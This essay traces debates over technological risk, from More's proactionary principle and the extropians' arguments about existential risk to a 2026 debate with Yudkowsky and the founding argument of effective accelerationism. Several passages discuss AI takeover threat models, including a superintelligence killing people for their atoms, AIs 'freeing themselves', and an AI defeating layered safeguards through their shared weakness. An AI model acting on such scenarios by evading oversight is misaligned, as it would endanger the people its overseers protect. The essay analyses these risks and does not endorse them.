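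Precaution has the reverse problem. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones, and critics objected that anyone who systematically discounts evidence on one side will end up with distorted beliefs. Triage invites the same objection. More's rankings would have been sensible if he had limited them to breaking ties between options with about equal expected harms, and they would still have favoured spending on dirty water over spending on remote, speculative risks.

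Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, doubt that either principle can serve as a decision procedure. Their main example is drilling for gas by hydraulic fracturing. An environmentalist's worst outcome is pollution and an investor's is a poor return, so both could claim to be acting with precaution while demanding opposite policies. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, is precautionary about fracturing and proactionary about wind and solar power. Holbrook and Briggle also point out that More never recommends acting in total ignorance, so the principles differ by degree in how much knowledge they require before action. The drug example had a clear answer because it supplied the probabilities and measured everything in lives. When people disagree about what to count, More's ten components leave most of the decision to judgement.

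### Two reworkings

The technology writer Kevin Kelly cut More's ten components to five and warned that More might not recognise the result. In *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, published in The Technium, Kelly argues that early tests catch first-order effects, such as whether a car's engine explodes, but that the worst problems tend to be second-order effects, which appear only when a technology is nearly everywhere. The first motorists worried about their brakes, not about smog, suburbs or traffic jams. Kelly concludes that people can learn what a technology does only by using it, and that nobody can ever declare one "proven safe", because users keep changing it and its surroundings.

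Kelly's five "pro-actions" follow from this. In his view, people should anticipate a technology's effects by every available means, imagining as many bad outcomes as good ones. They should keep assessing the technology for as long as it exists. They should rank risks, including natural ones and the risks of inaction. When harm occurs, they should compensate for it quickly and in proportion to the actual damage. And they should redirect a harmful technology to a better use instead of prohibiting it. His example is the insecticide DDT, which he would move from spraying crops to protecting households against malaria.

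Kelly differs from More most on timing. More wants a trigger for revisiting a decision later, whereas Kelly wants continuous assessment, which suits harms that build up slowly. Kelly is less convincing when he argues that prohibition does not work because banned technologies move elsewhere. He notes that the ban on nuclear weapons has not eliminated them, but an incomplete ban may still prevent a good deal of harm. He also recommends ending the use of DDT on crops, which the farmers who sprayed it would probably consider a prohibition.

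Max More uses the principle to defend people who want to take risks, and leaves everyone else alone. In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), the social theorist Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska turn that freedom into something closer to a duty to take risks for the sake of human progress. Holbrook and Briggle describe Fuller's plan for a new kind of welfare state, which would reward citizens for taking risks and protect them from the bad consequences. Fuller wants the state in charge because he thinks companies would pursue profit and neglect human potential. His model citizen is the "moral entrepreneur", who turns a crisis, often one of her own making, into a chance to learn something new.

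In *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's 'Knowing and Acting'* (2013), written with Fuller and colleagues, Briggle replied to Fuller and Lipinska. He accepts that a person can be "a proactionary" in outlook, but denies that any formula turns that outlook into policy. The welfare state raises this difficulty, since officials would have to decide which risks deserve a reward. It also conflicts with the Extropian Principles, in which More rejected coercion even for the common good, because a state that covers risk-takers' losses will have to tax cautious people to pay for them.

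## How concern about existential risk arose among the extropians

Four years before More drafted the proactionary principle, extropians were already arguing about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The most famous warning came from an outsider, the computer scientist Bill Joy, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to develop the idea, wrote for the extropians' mailing list. They shared the extropians' hopes for longer lives, uploaded minds and superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human one. They disagreed with other extropians about a few technologies whose first failure might leave no chance to recover.

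### Joy's call for relinquishment

In 1998 Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and left with part of a forthcoming book in which Kurzweil predicted that people would gain near immortality by merging with robots. Joy took the forecast seriously and was appalled. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would all produce things that can copy themselves, so that one machine or virus could become billions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large plants, but the new technologies might require only knowledge, so a small group or a careless laboratory could do unlimited damage.

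Joy first considered building defences. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy feared that such a system could malfunction and attack the biosphere itself. The only realistic course he saw was relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. The precedent is weak, because hardly anyone but armies wanted those weapons, whereas Joy expected companies everywhere to want the new technologies. He admitted that inspectors would need access to commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets.

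The two sides gave similar odds of human survival. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". A risk between 30 and 50 per cent would fit both estimates.

On the extropians' list, M. E. Smith predicted that many members would dislike Joy's essay because he thought the end of humanity "can and should be prevented". The reply began by distinguishing the end of "humanity as we know it" from the end of humanity altogether. For people who hoped to become posthuman, success as well as disaster could end humanity in its present form.

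More answered in May with Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued first that relinquishment could not work. Six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such medical and military value, and governments had failed to contain even nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. A partial ban would be worse than none, because responsible people would obey it and leave the most powerful tools to everyone else. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and have defences ready.

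More gave no figures, but an invented example illustrates his argument. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent without a ban. A ban that everyone obeys removes the risk, while a ban that fails raises it to 35 per cent by disarming the cautious. If the ban has a 1 per cent chance of holding, attempting it raises the overall risk to almost 35 per cent. Attempting a ban lowers the risk only if its chance of holding is greater than one in seven. More put the chance of success at "practically zero", so on his own premises he was right to reject it.

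He accepted what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment, such as designing nanomachines that stop working without a rare ingredient. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) likewise considered the technologies inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight.

More's second argument was that relinquishment would be wrong even if it were possible. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which believing in God is sensible because it requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. More thought Joy treated relinquishment as just as small a sacrifice, although it would leave billions of people with diseases that the new technologies might cure. More called ageing and death the "serial extinction" of humanity. But deaths from ageing, however terrible, differ from extinction in an important way, because they leave other people alive to keep looking for a cure.

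More went further and wrote that he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". On this view, even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not be the best choice for people who value knowledge and progress without limits. Evidence about risk could not settle such a disagreement about values. But More's position is hard to reconcile with the extropian principle of self-direction, because an extinction risk falls on everyone, including those who would have refused it.

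Joy had also cited a problem with liability law, which More would later prefer to precaution. No developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so compensation cannot make a developer bear the full cost of that risk.

By early 2001 few of the extropians' leading figures denied that the dangers existed. More granted that extropians had to keep working on the danger of unfriendly AI, and when a list member criticized the extropian principles for unbounded optimism, he replied that the institute had publicly shifted towards "challenges, risks, and dangers". Yudkowsky called the threats Joy described "more or less real" and his remedies "unworkable".

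### Bostrom's argument, premise by premise

Bostrom presented the first version of his paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. The institute published his announcement in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, where he wondered whether the paper might become one of its white papers. He was writing for people who already expected nanotechnology and superintelligence. He thanked Hanson, among others, for comments.

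In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, and its outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

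Bostrom's definition of existential risk is partly transhumanist, because the "potential" it refers to includes the potential to become posthuman. He divides existential disasters into four classes, only one of which is defined by sudden extinction.

| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, a badly programmed superintelligence |
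| Crunch | Humanity survives but can never become posthuman | Collapse without recovery, a world government that stops progress for good |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives in a very narrow and undesirable form | One uploaded mind takes over, a permanent tyranny |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Competition eliminates everyone who spends resources on anything but competing |

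A society that bans dangerous technologies forever could therefore bring about an existential disaster too. Bostrom did not blame technology for the risks, because a humanity that never developed it would have lost its potential anyway. He noted that a long delay could also count as what he called a "shriek" on some views about the people now alive, but left the question open. An extropian could accept nearly all of this argument.

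Bostrom's next premise is that people have almost no experience of such risks. He thought that, apart from a large asteroid or comet impact, there had probably been none worth considering until the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Some physicists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and Joy reports that a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Physicists later showed that this could not have happened. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. The triage clause that More later wrote would have ranked such a hypothetical danger below every known one.

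Bostrom's most important premise is that nobody can manage these risks by trial and error, because "There is no opportunity to learn from errors". With wars, epidemics and industrial accidents, people see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time. After an existential disaster, humanity would be extinct or unable to recover what it had lost. He concludes that people must take "a proactive approach", foreseeing new threats and making sacrifices in advance to prevent them. Two years later More chose a very similar name, the proactionary principle, for his alternative to precaution.

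This challenges the extropian case for optimism, which assumed that someone survives each failure and learns from it. People could still learn from smaller accidents along the way, and much of the later dispute is about how much.

Bostrom also argued that humanity's survival so far does not show that extinction is unlikely. Suppose disasters sterilise 999 out of every 1,000 planets with life before anyone intelligent evolves. Every observer would live on one of the remaining planets and see an unbroken record of survival. They would see the same record if disasters were rare, so it cannot show that the next one is unlikely. This is a good reply to people who are confident that humanity will avoid extinction, but it does not weaken most of the extropians' evidence, because people do survive to record failures against disease, hunger and scarcity.

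Bostrom argues that markets will not solve the problem either. Someone who reduces an existential risk protects everybody but can charge almost nobody for it, so private effort will fall short. Future generations also benefit, and they cannot pay at all. This argument from ordinary economics was uncomfortable for a movement that trusted spontaneous order.

Bostrom thought it would be "misguided" to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent. This was his "subjective opinion", and his arguments do little to support a specific number. For instance, he considered the absence of visible aliens but concluded that he could infer little from it about humanity's prospects. He ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of extinction, and the machines he had in mind still don't exist. But his case doesn't depend on the figure, since he thought even a 1 per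 cent chance would deserve very serious attention.

From these premises he derived a rule of thumb he called Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. More's complaint that precaution always assumes the worst does not apply to Maxipok, which takes account of probabilities. Suppose one policy would make everyone rich but carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and another would bring modest comfort with an 8 per cent risk. Maximin, which compares policies only by their worst outcomes, ignores the difference in risk because extinction is the worst case under both. Bostrom joked that under maximin everyone should start partying. Maxipok favours the second policy because it has a 92 per cent chance of an okay outcome, compared with 90 per cent for the first.

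The rule leads to an absurd choice if two policies carry risks of 10 and 9.99 per cent and the safer one means centuries of misery. Bostrom called it a "prima facie suggestion" for this sort of reason, and acknowledged other moral aims.

Bostrom agreed with More that nobody could fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology. He proposed differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Vaccines and sensors should come before engineered pathogens, for example. His paper, which gave existential risk its definition, put superintelligence among the technologies to develop early, although it was the technology that worried Yudkowsky most in later years. Bostrom reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help them survive nanotechnology.

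Bostrom differed most from the extropians on the use of force. If a country refused to regulate a technology that could destroy the biosphere, he thought a coalition of other countries should first apply pressure and then, as a last resort, attack. He also favoured better surveillance, partly because it would make regulation easier to enforce. A power able to prevent every breach might also be able to stop progress permanently, which he classed as a type of existential risk called a "crunch". He recognised this danger as well as the danger of unregulated technology, but offered no way to compare them.

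### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. In 1996, when he calculated that the Singularity would come by about 2025, he wanted it as soon as possible. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled growing up reading rebuttals to predictions of famine and resource depletion. He had seen history as a long fight between scientists and the sort of people who once opposed vaccination and steam engines. People who said that technology has risks as well as benefits seemed to him to be seeking applause or plotting to regulate it.

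In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky traces the first doubts about his optimism to an argument in 1997 or 1998 over whether defence against nanotechnology would be easy. When other enthusiasts spoke of impregnable walls of diamond, he pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon. During the argument he noticed for the first time that intelligent life might not survive. He suspected that he had missed this because he was too attached to the benefits he expected. This is only one man's account of himself, but it illustrates how adopting optimism as an attitude can keep someone from noticing a risk. His plan barely changed. He decided to run "full steam ahead on AI", now in order to have it before nanotechnology.

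Yudkowsky was not yet afraid of AI because he expected a superintelligence to be good. If moral truths exist, he reasoned, it would discover them, and if they don't, nothing of value could be lost. On the list, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that any correct moral reasoning would bind the beings who came after the Singularity. Bostrom replied that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". He pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, and he saw no threshold of intelligence above which wickedness becomes impossible.

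The next day, Bostrom (1998) added that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by "good", but that its designers should still build in a moral system. Yudkowsky had called this "exactly the wrong answer". Bostrom's view is more plausible, because a machine could predict every human moral judgement correctly and still have no motive to act on any of them.

A month later, Yudkowsky attacked optimism itself. He told the list that "The future isn't a playground, it's a minefield" and that advancing technology kept making it cheaper to wipe out human life. More (1999) asked him to read the principle of practical optimism before attacking it, since it did not imply a future without dangers. Half an hour later, Yudkowsky (1999) quoted a line in which extropians acknowledge problems but do not let them "dominate our thinking". He answered that problems *should* dominate it, that survival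 had to come first, and that someone "has to keep track of the threats".

At this stage the danger made him more impatient. In March 1999, in the thread *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance and warned that without some transhuman intelligence "real soon", "we're dead meat". He thought 2020 was a realistic date for an AI that could improve itself beyond human level, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. On his most optimistic schedule, the AI project would succeed in 2006, but the war could come as early as 2003. On both schedules, AI would come too late, so each year by which it could be brought forward seemed to improve the odds. A member called den Otter concluded that people needed a spacecraft to escape in.

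The argument for speed depends on the AI being safe. If it is as dangerous as the war, building it first does not improve humanity's chances of survival. Yudkowsky had begun to see this problem. In the same thread, he raised the possibility that later superintelligences might be "sensitive to the initial conditions", in which case their first designers' choices would matter.

In April 1999, Yudkowsky announced a separate mailing list for Singularitarians, people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, and called the extropians' list its "original parent" (Yudkowsky 1999, *LIST*). The two groups overlapped. When someone invited extropians to join the Singularitarians the following January, More replied that many extropians had long been singularitarians.

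In 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treated the safety of AI as a design problem. It described the features a mind would need to be reliably benevolent, and how its psychology might differ from a human's. Yudkowsky no longer expected goodness to follow from intelligence alone, but he still meant to build such a mind.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the decisive change in his thinking to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised that the machine would have killed everyone, insofar as the proposals were coherent enough to do anything. He recalls that he had argued carefully for accepting the risk of a mistake without ever feeling that the mistake could happen. He had not understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me". Good arguments for taking a risk don't reduce it, and neither does being the best of the available projects.

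He concluded that he should have said, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe". This rule is stricter than most versions of the precautionary principle. It also differs from Maxipok, because if other people will cross the minefield anyway and take everyone with them, the cautious person may improve the odds by going first.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, made a similar objection in the comments on the essay. He thought that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a project that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race and have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness is not a separate module that can be added to a finished AI, and that researchers must forget their rivals and the time pressure before they can see what the problem requires.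 Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, said there was no point in finishing sooner without knowing that the outcome would be good.

Nesov was right that success is worthless if it is fatal, but as Legg pointed out, one laboratory's caution does not stop the others. Together, these points suggest that laboratories have to be cautious collectively, a conclusion Yudkowsky eventually reached.

Yudkowsky made an exception to his support for technology where it could end everything, but he kept most of the rest of his outlook. In 2008 he still thought his younger self had been broadly right about the enemies of progress, and that slow approval of medicines killed more people than it saved. A commenter quoted a December 2002 message in which Yudkowsky wanted research organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence.

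### The debate of January 2026

More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online on 9 January 2026 to argue about AI. The Mindplex account of the meeting is by an openly transhumanist writer. It credits many of the replies only to "other participants" and reports almost nothing of Sandberg's own view, so it is a better guide to the arguments than to who made them.

Yudkowsky believed that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die. An AI could kill people without hating them, because it might use their atoms for something else. Developers cannot inspect the inner workings of today's large language models, so they do not know how or why the models do what they do. He considered his old Friendly AI programme a failure, because the field had moved to "black box" systems that he thought nearly impossible to align with human values. He therefore wanted a global treaty under which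 the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. If humanity survived, he would call the policy a success even if it started a conventional war.

Max More replied that forgoing advanced AI is also dangerous, because ageing will otherwise kill everyone now alive. Others preferred layering many imperfect safeguards, known as the Swiss cheese model, to what they saw as Yudkowsky's demand for perfection. They also suggested that language models may be only tools for building the next kind of AI, which could be a "white box" that reasons as openly as a scientist. Yudkowsky had once argued on the list that self-improving AI would advance explosively, a prospect the enthusiasts still found hopeful but he now found terrifying.

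Many of the arguments in this debate had been made before. In a thread of August 1999, More argued that even superintelligent beings "should benefit from cooperation and exchange". Den Otter did not see why a being that could expand its own mind at will would need to cooperate with anyone.

| Argument in January 2026 | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Destroying the world requires one IQ point less every 18 months | Yudkowsky, 1999: it requires less and less cash |
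| AI could save everyone now alive from ageing | More, 2000: ageing is "serial extinction" |
| Build a "technological immune system" | Drexler's shield against replicators, which Joy rejected in 2000 |
| Augment human brains and merge with AI | More and Kurzweil, 2000 |
| Live with AI through trade and mutual concessions | More, 1999: cooperation and exchange |
| Enforce a treaty by bombing | Bostrom, 2002: force as a last resort |

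The black-box argument was newer, because it concerned machines that people were already using. The Mindplex writer answers that human beings are black boxes too. That is true, but people have long experience of one another and roughly equal powers, and neither would be true of a superintelligence. The suggestion of a white box helps the optimists more, but it is a hope about a future design and gives no reason to trust present ones.

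The case for layered safeguards depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose four safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their faults are unrelated, all four will miss only one action in 10,000. If a single weakness defeats them all, they will miss one in ten, no better than one safeguard. Layers work well against accidents but much less well against a machine clever enough to look for the shared weakness.

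Speakers also debated how people should treat AIs, which went beyond the old exchanges. Some wanted people to be aligned with AIs as well as AIs with people, and warned that AIs treated as slaves would find ways to free themselves. In a recorded interview shown beforehand, Kurzweil predicted that people would come to regard AI as conscious regardless of what scientists could prove. Neither point answers Yudkowsky, who fears that an AI with no grievance against people would kill them to use their atoms.

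Mindplex reports no concession from anyone. Yudkowsky remained sceptical that augmented humans could keep pace with AI, and the others still considered the failure to build AI an existential risk in itself. Vita-More remarked that the four of them were good people who had known one another for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." The Mindplex writer took this as a sign that humans and AIs could live with their differences too. But old friends can disagree safely because none of them can overpower the rest, which may not be true of humans and AIs.

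## The founding argument of effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, began in 2022, when a few strangers on Twitter took up the optimists' side of an argument about AI that More and Yudkowsky had been having for more than twenty years. Its supporters want technological progress, above all in AI, to go faster, and they oppose central control of it. Its founders offered a new argument based on thermodynamics, whereas the extropians had argued from past progress and the value of freedom.

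### Late nights on Twitter

The founders met in Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. One of them, who goes by bayeslord, recalled sessions of five to twenty people at three or four in the morning, according to rough notes from a March 2023 conversation (diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*). The group made fun of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and have often prioritized AI safety, and chose a name to tease them.

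Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* dates the first e/acc tweets to 31 May 2022. On the same day, a user called swarthy published a numbered list of principles. Swarthy wrote that humanity's main goal is to preserve the light of consciousness, and that "technocapital", meaning markets and technology seen as one self-reinforcing process, is speeding up and cannot be stopped. Swarthy also granted that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life in our corner of the universe, and added that stalling has risks too. E/acc therefore acknowledged existential risk from the start. However, swarthy's claim that nobody can stop the process is in tension with another point on the list, that people can affect it right now.

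bayeslord also had a more serious motive. In 2019 Bostrom had published a paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might destroy civilisation by default. bayeslord took it as a recommendation for world government, predictive policing and universal surveillance, and feared that people with growing influence over AI policy half agreed. Bostrom had discussed these measures as what preventing such a disaster might take, and had discussed their dangers as well. Even so, e/acc was partly a reaction to the line of thought that he had begun among the extropians.

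The best-known founder called himself Beff Jezos, after the founder of Amazon. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the movement's main theoretical text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July. Fortune (2023) reported that Forbes had identified Jezos in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and founded the AI hardware company Extropic. According to Fridman's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, an interview recorded later that month, the journalists matched his voice in public talks with his voice in Twitter Spaces, searched company filings and contacted his investors. He then confirmed his identity. In Hsu's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 episode of the Manifold podcast, Verdon said that he had wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his status, and that he had meant the name to make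 them suspect somebody at Amazon.

### What the founders took from Nick Land

The "accelerationism" in the name comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher who since the 1990s has described capitalism as a loop that nobody controls, in which profits pay for better machines and better machines bring more profits. Jezos and bayeslord credit Land in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

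The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published a manifesto for faster technological progress later in 2023, summarised Land's history in the March conversation. Science, finance and engineering came together a few centuries ago, and economic growth took off. On this view, the takeoff was already an intelligence explosion, because a company is a crude AI made of people and machines. Andreessen concluded that people had spent 300 years building AI the hard way and would now build it properly.

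Land never promised that people would benefit. Another speaker, Amjad, described Land's capitalism as an alien intelligence with its own aims, and Andreessen added that in this picture people may be its slaves. Some left-wing accelerationists had wanted to speed up capitalism in order to break it. The speakers agreed that e/acc differs from both because its supporters think the process is good. Those supporters kept Land's account of capitalism but reversed his judgment of it. Their judgment needs its own argument, because someone could accept the same account and be horrified.

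Older accelerationists were unimpressed. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) calls the movement "a centrist accelerationism" and quotes with amusement a tweet by Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who described himself as a moderate Democrat seeking human abundance. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) objects that e/acc still follows Land in presenting technology's advance as inevitable, which it says puts human dignity second.

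### The argument in steps

Jezos and bayeslord describe their text as quickly assembled notes and leave readers to connect the points. This section sets out their argument in order.

1. Matter with a supply of energy adapts to capture more free energy, meaning energy available to do work, and physics makes futures with more of this adaptation exponentially more likely.
2. Life, intelligence and markets continue the same process.
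3. Variance, or variety among the things that compete, makes adaptation faster.
4. Central control suppresses variance, and the controllers lack the information they would need to do better.
5. The process does not depend on biology, so minds may run on any material, or "substrate".
6. People ought to want what the process favours.
7. Therefore people should accelerate it, whatever substrate minds run on.

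Jezos and bayeslord never defend the sixth step separately. They write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". Without a premise like that, the first five steps don't support any conclusion about what people should do.

### What dissipative adaptation shows

The first premise comes from Jeremy England, a physicist who developed the theory of dissipative adaptation at MIT in the 2010s. England began with a result by Gavin Crooks about systems that exchange heat with their surroundings. If a process gives off heat Q at temperature T, it is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the same process running backwards, where k is Boltzmann's constant. For Q = 10kT, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Processes that give off a lot of heat are therefore hard to undo. Jezos and bayeslord cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that combines three related but separate results.

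Crooks's ratio compares a process with its own reversal, but Premise 1 requires a comparison between two different futures. England derived a formula for that comparison, in which the relative likelihood of two outcomes depends on their energies, how easily the system can reach each of them, and how much work it absorbs and gives off along the way. If the first two factors are equal, the outcome that follows more absorbed work tends to be more likely. For example, particles in an oscillating field may drift into an arrangement that resonates with the field, because a burst of absorbed energy carries them over a barrier and they then lose the energy they would need to get back.

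This result means that matter can become well suited to an energy source without a designer or anything that copies itself. But the first two factors are rarely equal, and either can outweigh the third. England's work does not show that matter in general maximises its capture of energy, that life had to arise, or that a society that burns more fuel is more likely to last. The phrase "exponentially favors" in the *Notes* is true of one term in the formula when the others are held fixed.

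Verdon's favourite illustration has a similar problem. He told Fridman that people are far better at producing heat than a rock of similar mass. A resting person gives off about 100 watts, but a 70-kilogram slab of dark rock, a metre square and under three centimetres thick, turns several hundred watts of midday sun into heat. Verdon also counted electricity, and people in rich countries do produce more heat than the slab when their fuel and electricity use is included. But if the aim were to produce entropy, covering the deserts in black paint would also be a decent way to do it.

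### From life to markets

According to premise 2, evolution is a special case of this adaptation, and intelligence is a faster version of it that lets an organism find patterns and use them to get resources. In Jezos and bayeslord's account, "meta-organisms" such as companies and states form a level above single minds. These compete, and capitalism typically directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole.

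This is reasonable as a loose description of markets, since companies vary, the failures close, and others copy the successes. The inference that what is useful to customers is also useful to civilisation is weaker, because a factory that saves money by polluting a river will attract capital too. The claim that evolution favours intelligence also needs qualifying, since bacteria have lasted more than three billion years without intelligence and still vastly outnumber intelligent organisms.

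The most doubtful part of the argument is about consciousness. Jezos and bayeslord posit that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale. They conclude that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which think but feel nothing, because these would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. They offer no evidence for this. If feeling uses energy and adds nothing to performance, premise 1 implies that zombies would have the advantage. A future in which zombies prevailed would be one of the existential disasters that Bostrom called whimpers. Anyone who wants to preserve consciousness needs a better reason than a hunch about thermodynamics to think this won't happen.

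Premise 5 is easier to accept. Nobody has shown that minds must be biological, and many extropians hoped to be uploaded. But Jezos and bayeslord also call attachment to the human form anthropocentric and compare it to the belief that the sun goes round the earth. That belief was a factual error, whereas wanting human beings to survive is a preference. They then argue that humans would not exist if every earlier species had feared its own successors. The successors were the ones who benefited, however, and people who expect AI to be humanity's successor fear the same outcome.

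### Fisher's theorem and the value of variance

Jezos and bayeslord rely on the geneticist Ronald Fisher for premise 3. In their wording, average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection is narrower. It covers only the change due to selection, which raises a population's mean fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the part of the variation that parents reliably pass on. Harmful mutations or a worsening environment can lower the mean at the same time.

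Suppose that fitness measures surviving offspring and that offspring inherit their parents' fitness. If half of a population has fitness 1.0 and half has 1.2, the mean is 1.1, and the variance is 0.01 because each type lies 0.1 from the mean. A generation later, the fitter type makes up 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.1, or about 54.5 per cent, of the population, and mean fitness has risen by about 0.009 to 1.109. When generations do not overlap, the rise equals the variance divided by the mean, here 0.01 / 1.1.

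The calculation gives the same result whether the two types are wheat plants or strains of a virus, even if the fitter strain makes people sicker. "Fitter" means only that a type will be more common later, and the theorem doesn't show whether that would be an improvement.

More variance is not always an advantage, even if only fitness matters. Suppose the types have fitness 0.8 and 1.2. The variance is now 0.04, and the mean rises by 0.04 in a generation, more than four times as fast as in the first population. But it rises from 1.0 to 1.04, while the first population's mean goes from 1.1 to 1.109. The more varied population climbs faster because it has worse members to lose, and it overtakes the other only in the fifth generation. Both end up at 1.2, where there is no variance left for selection to act on.

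The founders' argument is helped by the fact that selection uses up variety. A society that wants to keep adapting therefore needs a steady supply of new attempts, and a regulator who approves only familiar designs will cut off that supply. Economists and biologists could both agree with this. Whether more variety is worth having in a given case still depends on how bad the failures are and who suffers them.

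In the March 2023 conversation, Verdon granted that more variance brings more potential for harm as well as for gain. Hsu told him in 2026 that critics would gladly take as much variance as possible, provided the chance of a very bad outcome for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that this trade is impossible because the same extremes contain both the disasters and the breakthroughs. But venture capitalists, whom he admires for seeking extreme outcomes, already make such a trade, since they can lose only the money they put in and can gain many times as much.

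### The "will of the universe"

The most common philosophical objection to e/acc is that premise 6 derives an "ought" from an "is". The Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that no conclusion about what people should do follows from facts alone. A reader of the *Notes* illustrated this with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines, on the grounds that the universe wills her nitrogen and phosphorus to return to the soil. The doctor then spends the visit explaining nitrogen mineralisation. The chemistry may be correct, but it gives the doctor no reason to withhold treatment.

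The defenders reply that they value life and intelligence, and that physics is only a guide to preserving them. swarthy's list begins with the goal of preserving consciousness, and in 2023 Verdon told Fridman that people who cherish this rare state of matter have a responsibility to spread it, since "the options are to grow or die". On this reading the doctor is plainly wrong, because letting patients die does nothing to preserve life.

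The reply works logically because it adds a value to the argument's premises, and most people would accept some version of that value. But "the universe favours growth" is no longer enough to support the conclusion, and the founders have to show that faster technological progress makes life and intelligence safer. A person can share the value entirely and still want to delay one technology that might end both. Fridman raised the case of Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who agrees that AI development resembles evolution and for that reason fears that AIs will displace people. Verdon answered that markets are breeding AI as people once bred wolves into dogs, by keeping the useful ones. The comparison fits today's products, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence, because wolves were not cleverer than the people who bred them.

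Another difficulty is that if physics guarantees a grander future, nobody needs a movement to bring it about, and if it doesn't, physics is no reason to think the movement will succeed. Verdon's best answer is that the trend is certain only overall, and each group can choose whether to be part of it, but groups that refuse will fall behind those that accept. Read that way, "accelerate or die" is a claim about competition, which people can assess without thermodynamics. Competition is a serious reason for one group not to slow down alone, but a weaker reason if all of them would slow down together.

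### The argument that does not need the physics

Premise 4 is the strongest part of the case, and it doesn't depend on the claims about entropy. It comes from Hayek's argument about prices and planners, which the extropians had already adopted. Jezos and bayeslord add arguments from engineering. Officials who intervene in an economy rely on simple models of cause and effect, while society is chaotic, so small errors grow. Reports lose accuracy as they pass up a hierarchy. Even a state that watched everybody would have to reduce what it saw to rules that people can understand. A system with a single centre fails if someone corrupts that centre.

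Verdon expanded on the last point when talking to Fridman. A quantum computer protects information by spreading it out, so that a fault in one place cannot destroy it, and he wants the same for society. He cited the recent example of OpenAI, where a few board members had come close to bringing down the company in November 2023. He also argued that even an AI chief executive would struggle if 10,000 employees all reported to it. In large firms, by his account, programmers instead correct their own code within the day, a manager checks on perhaps five of them each week, and those higher up watch more people over longer periods.

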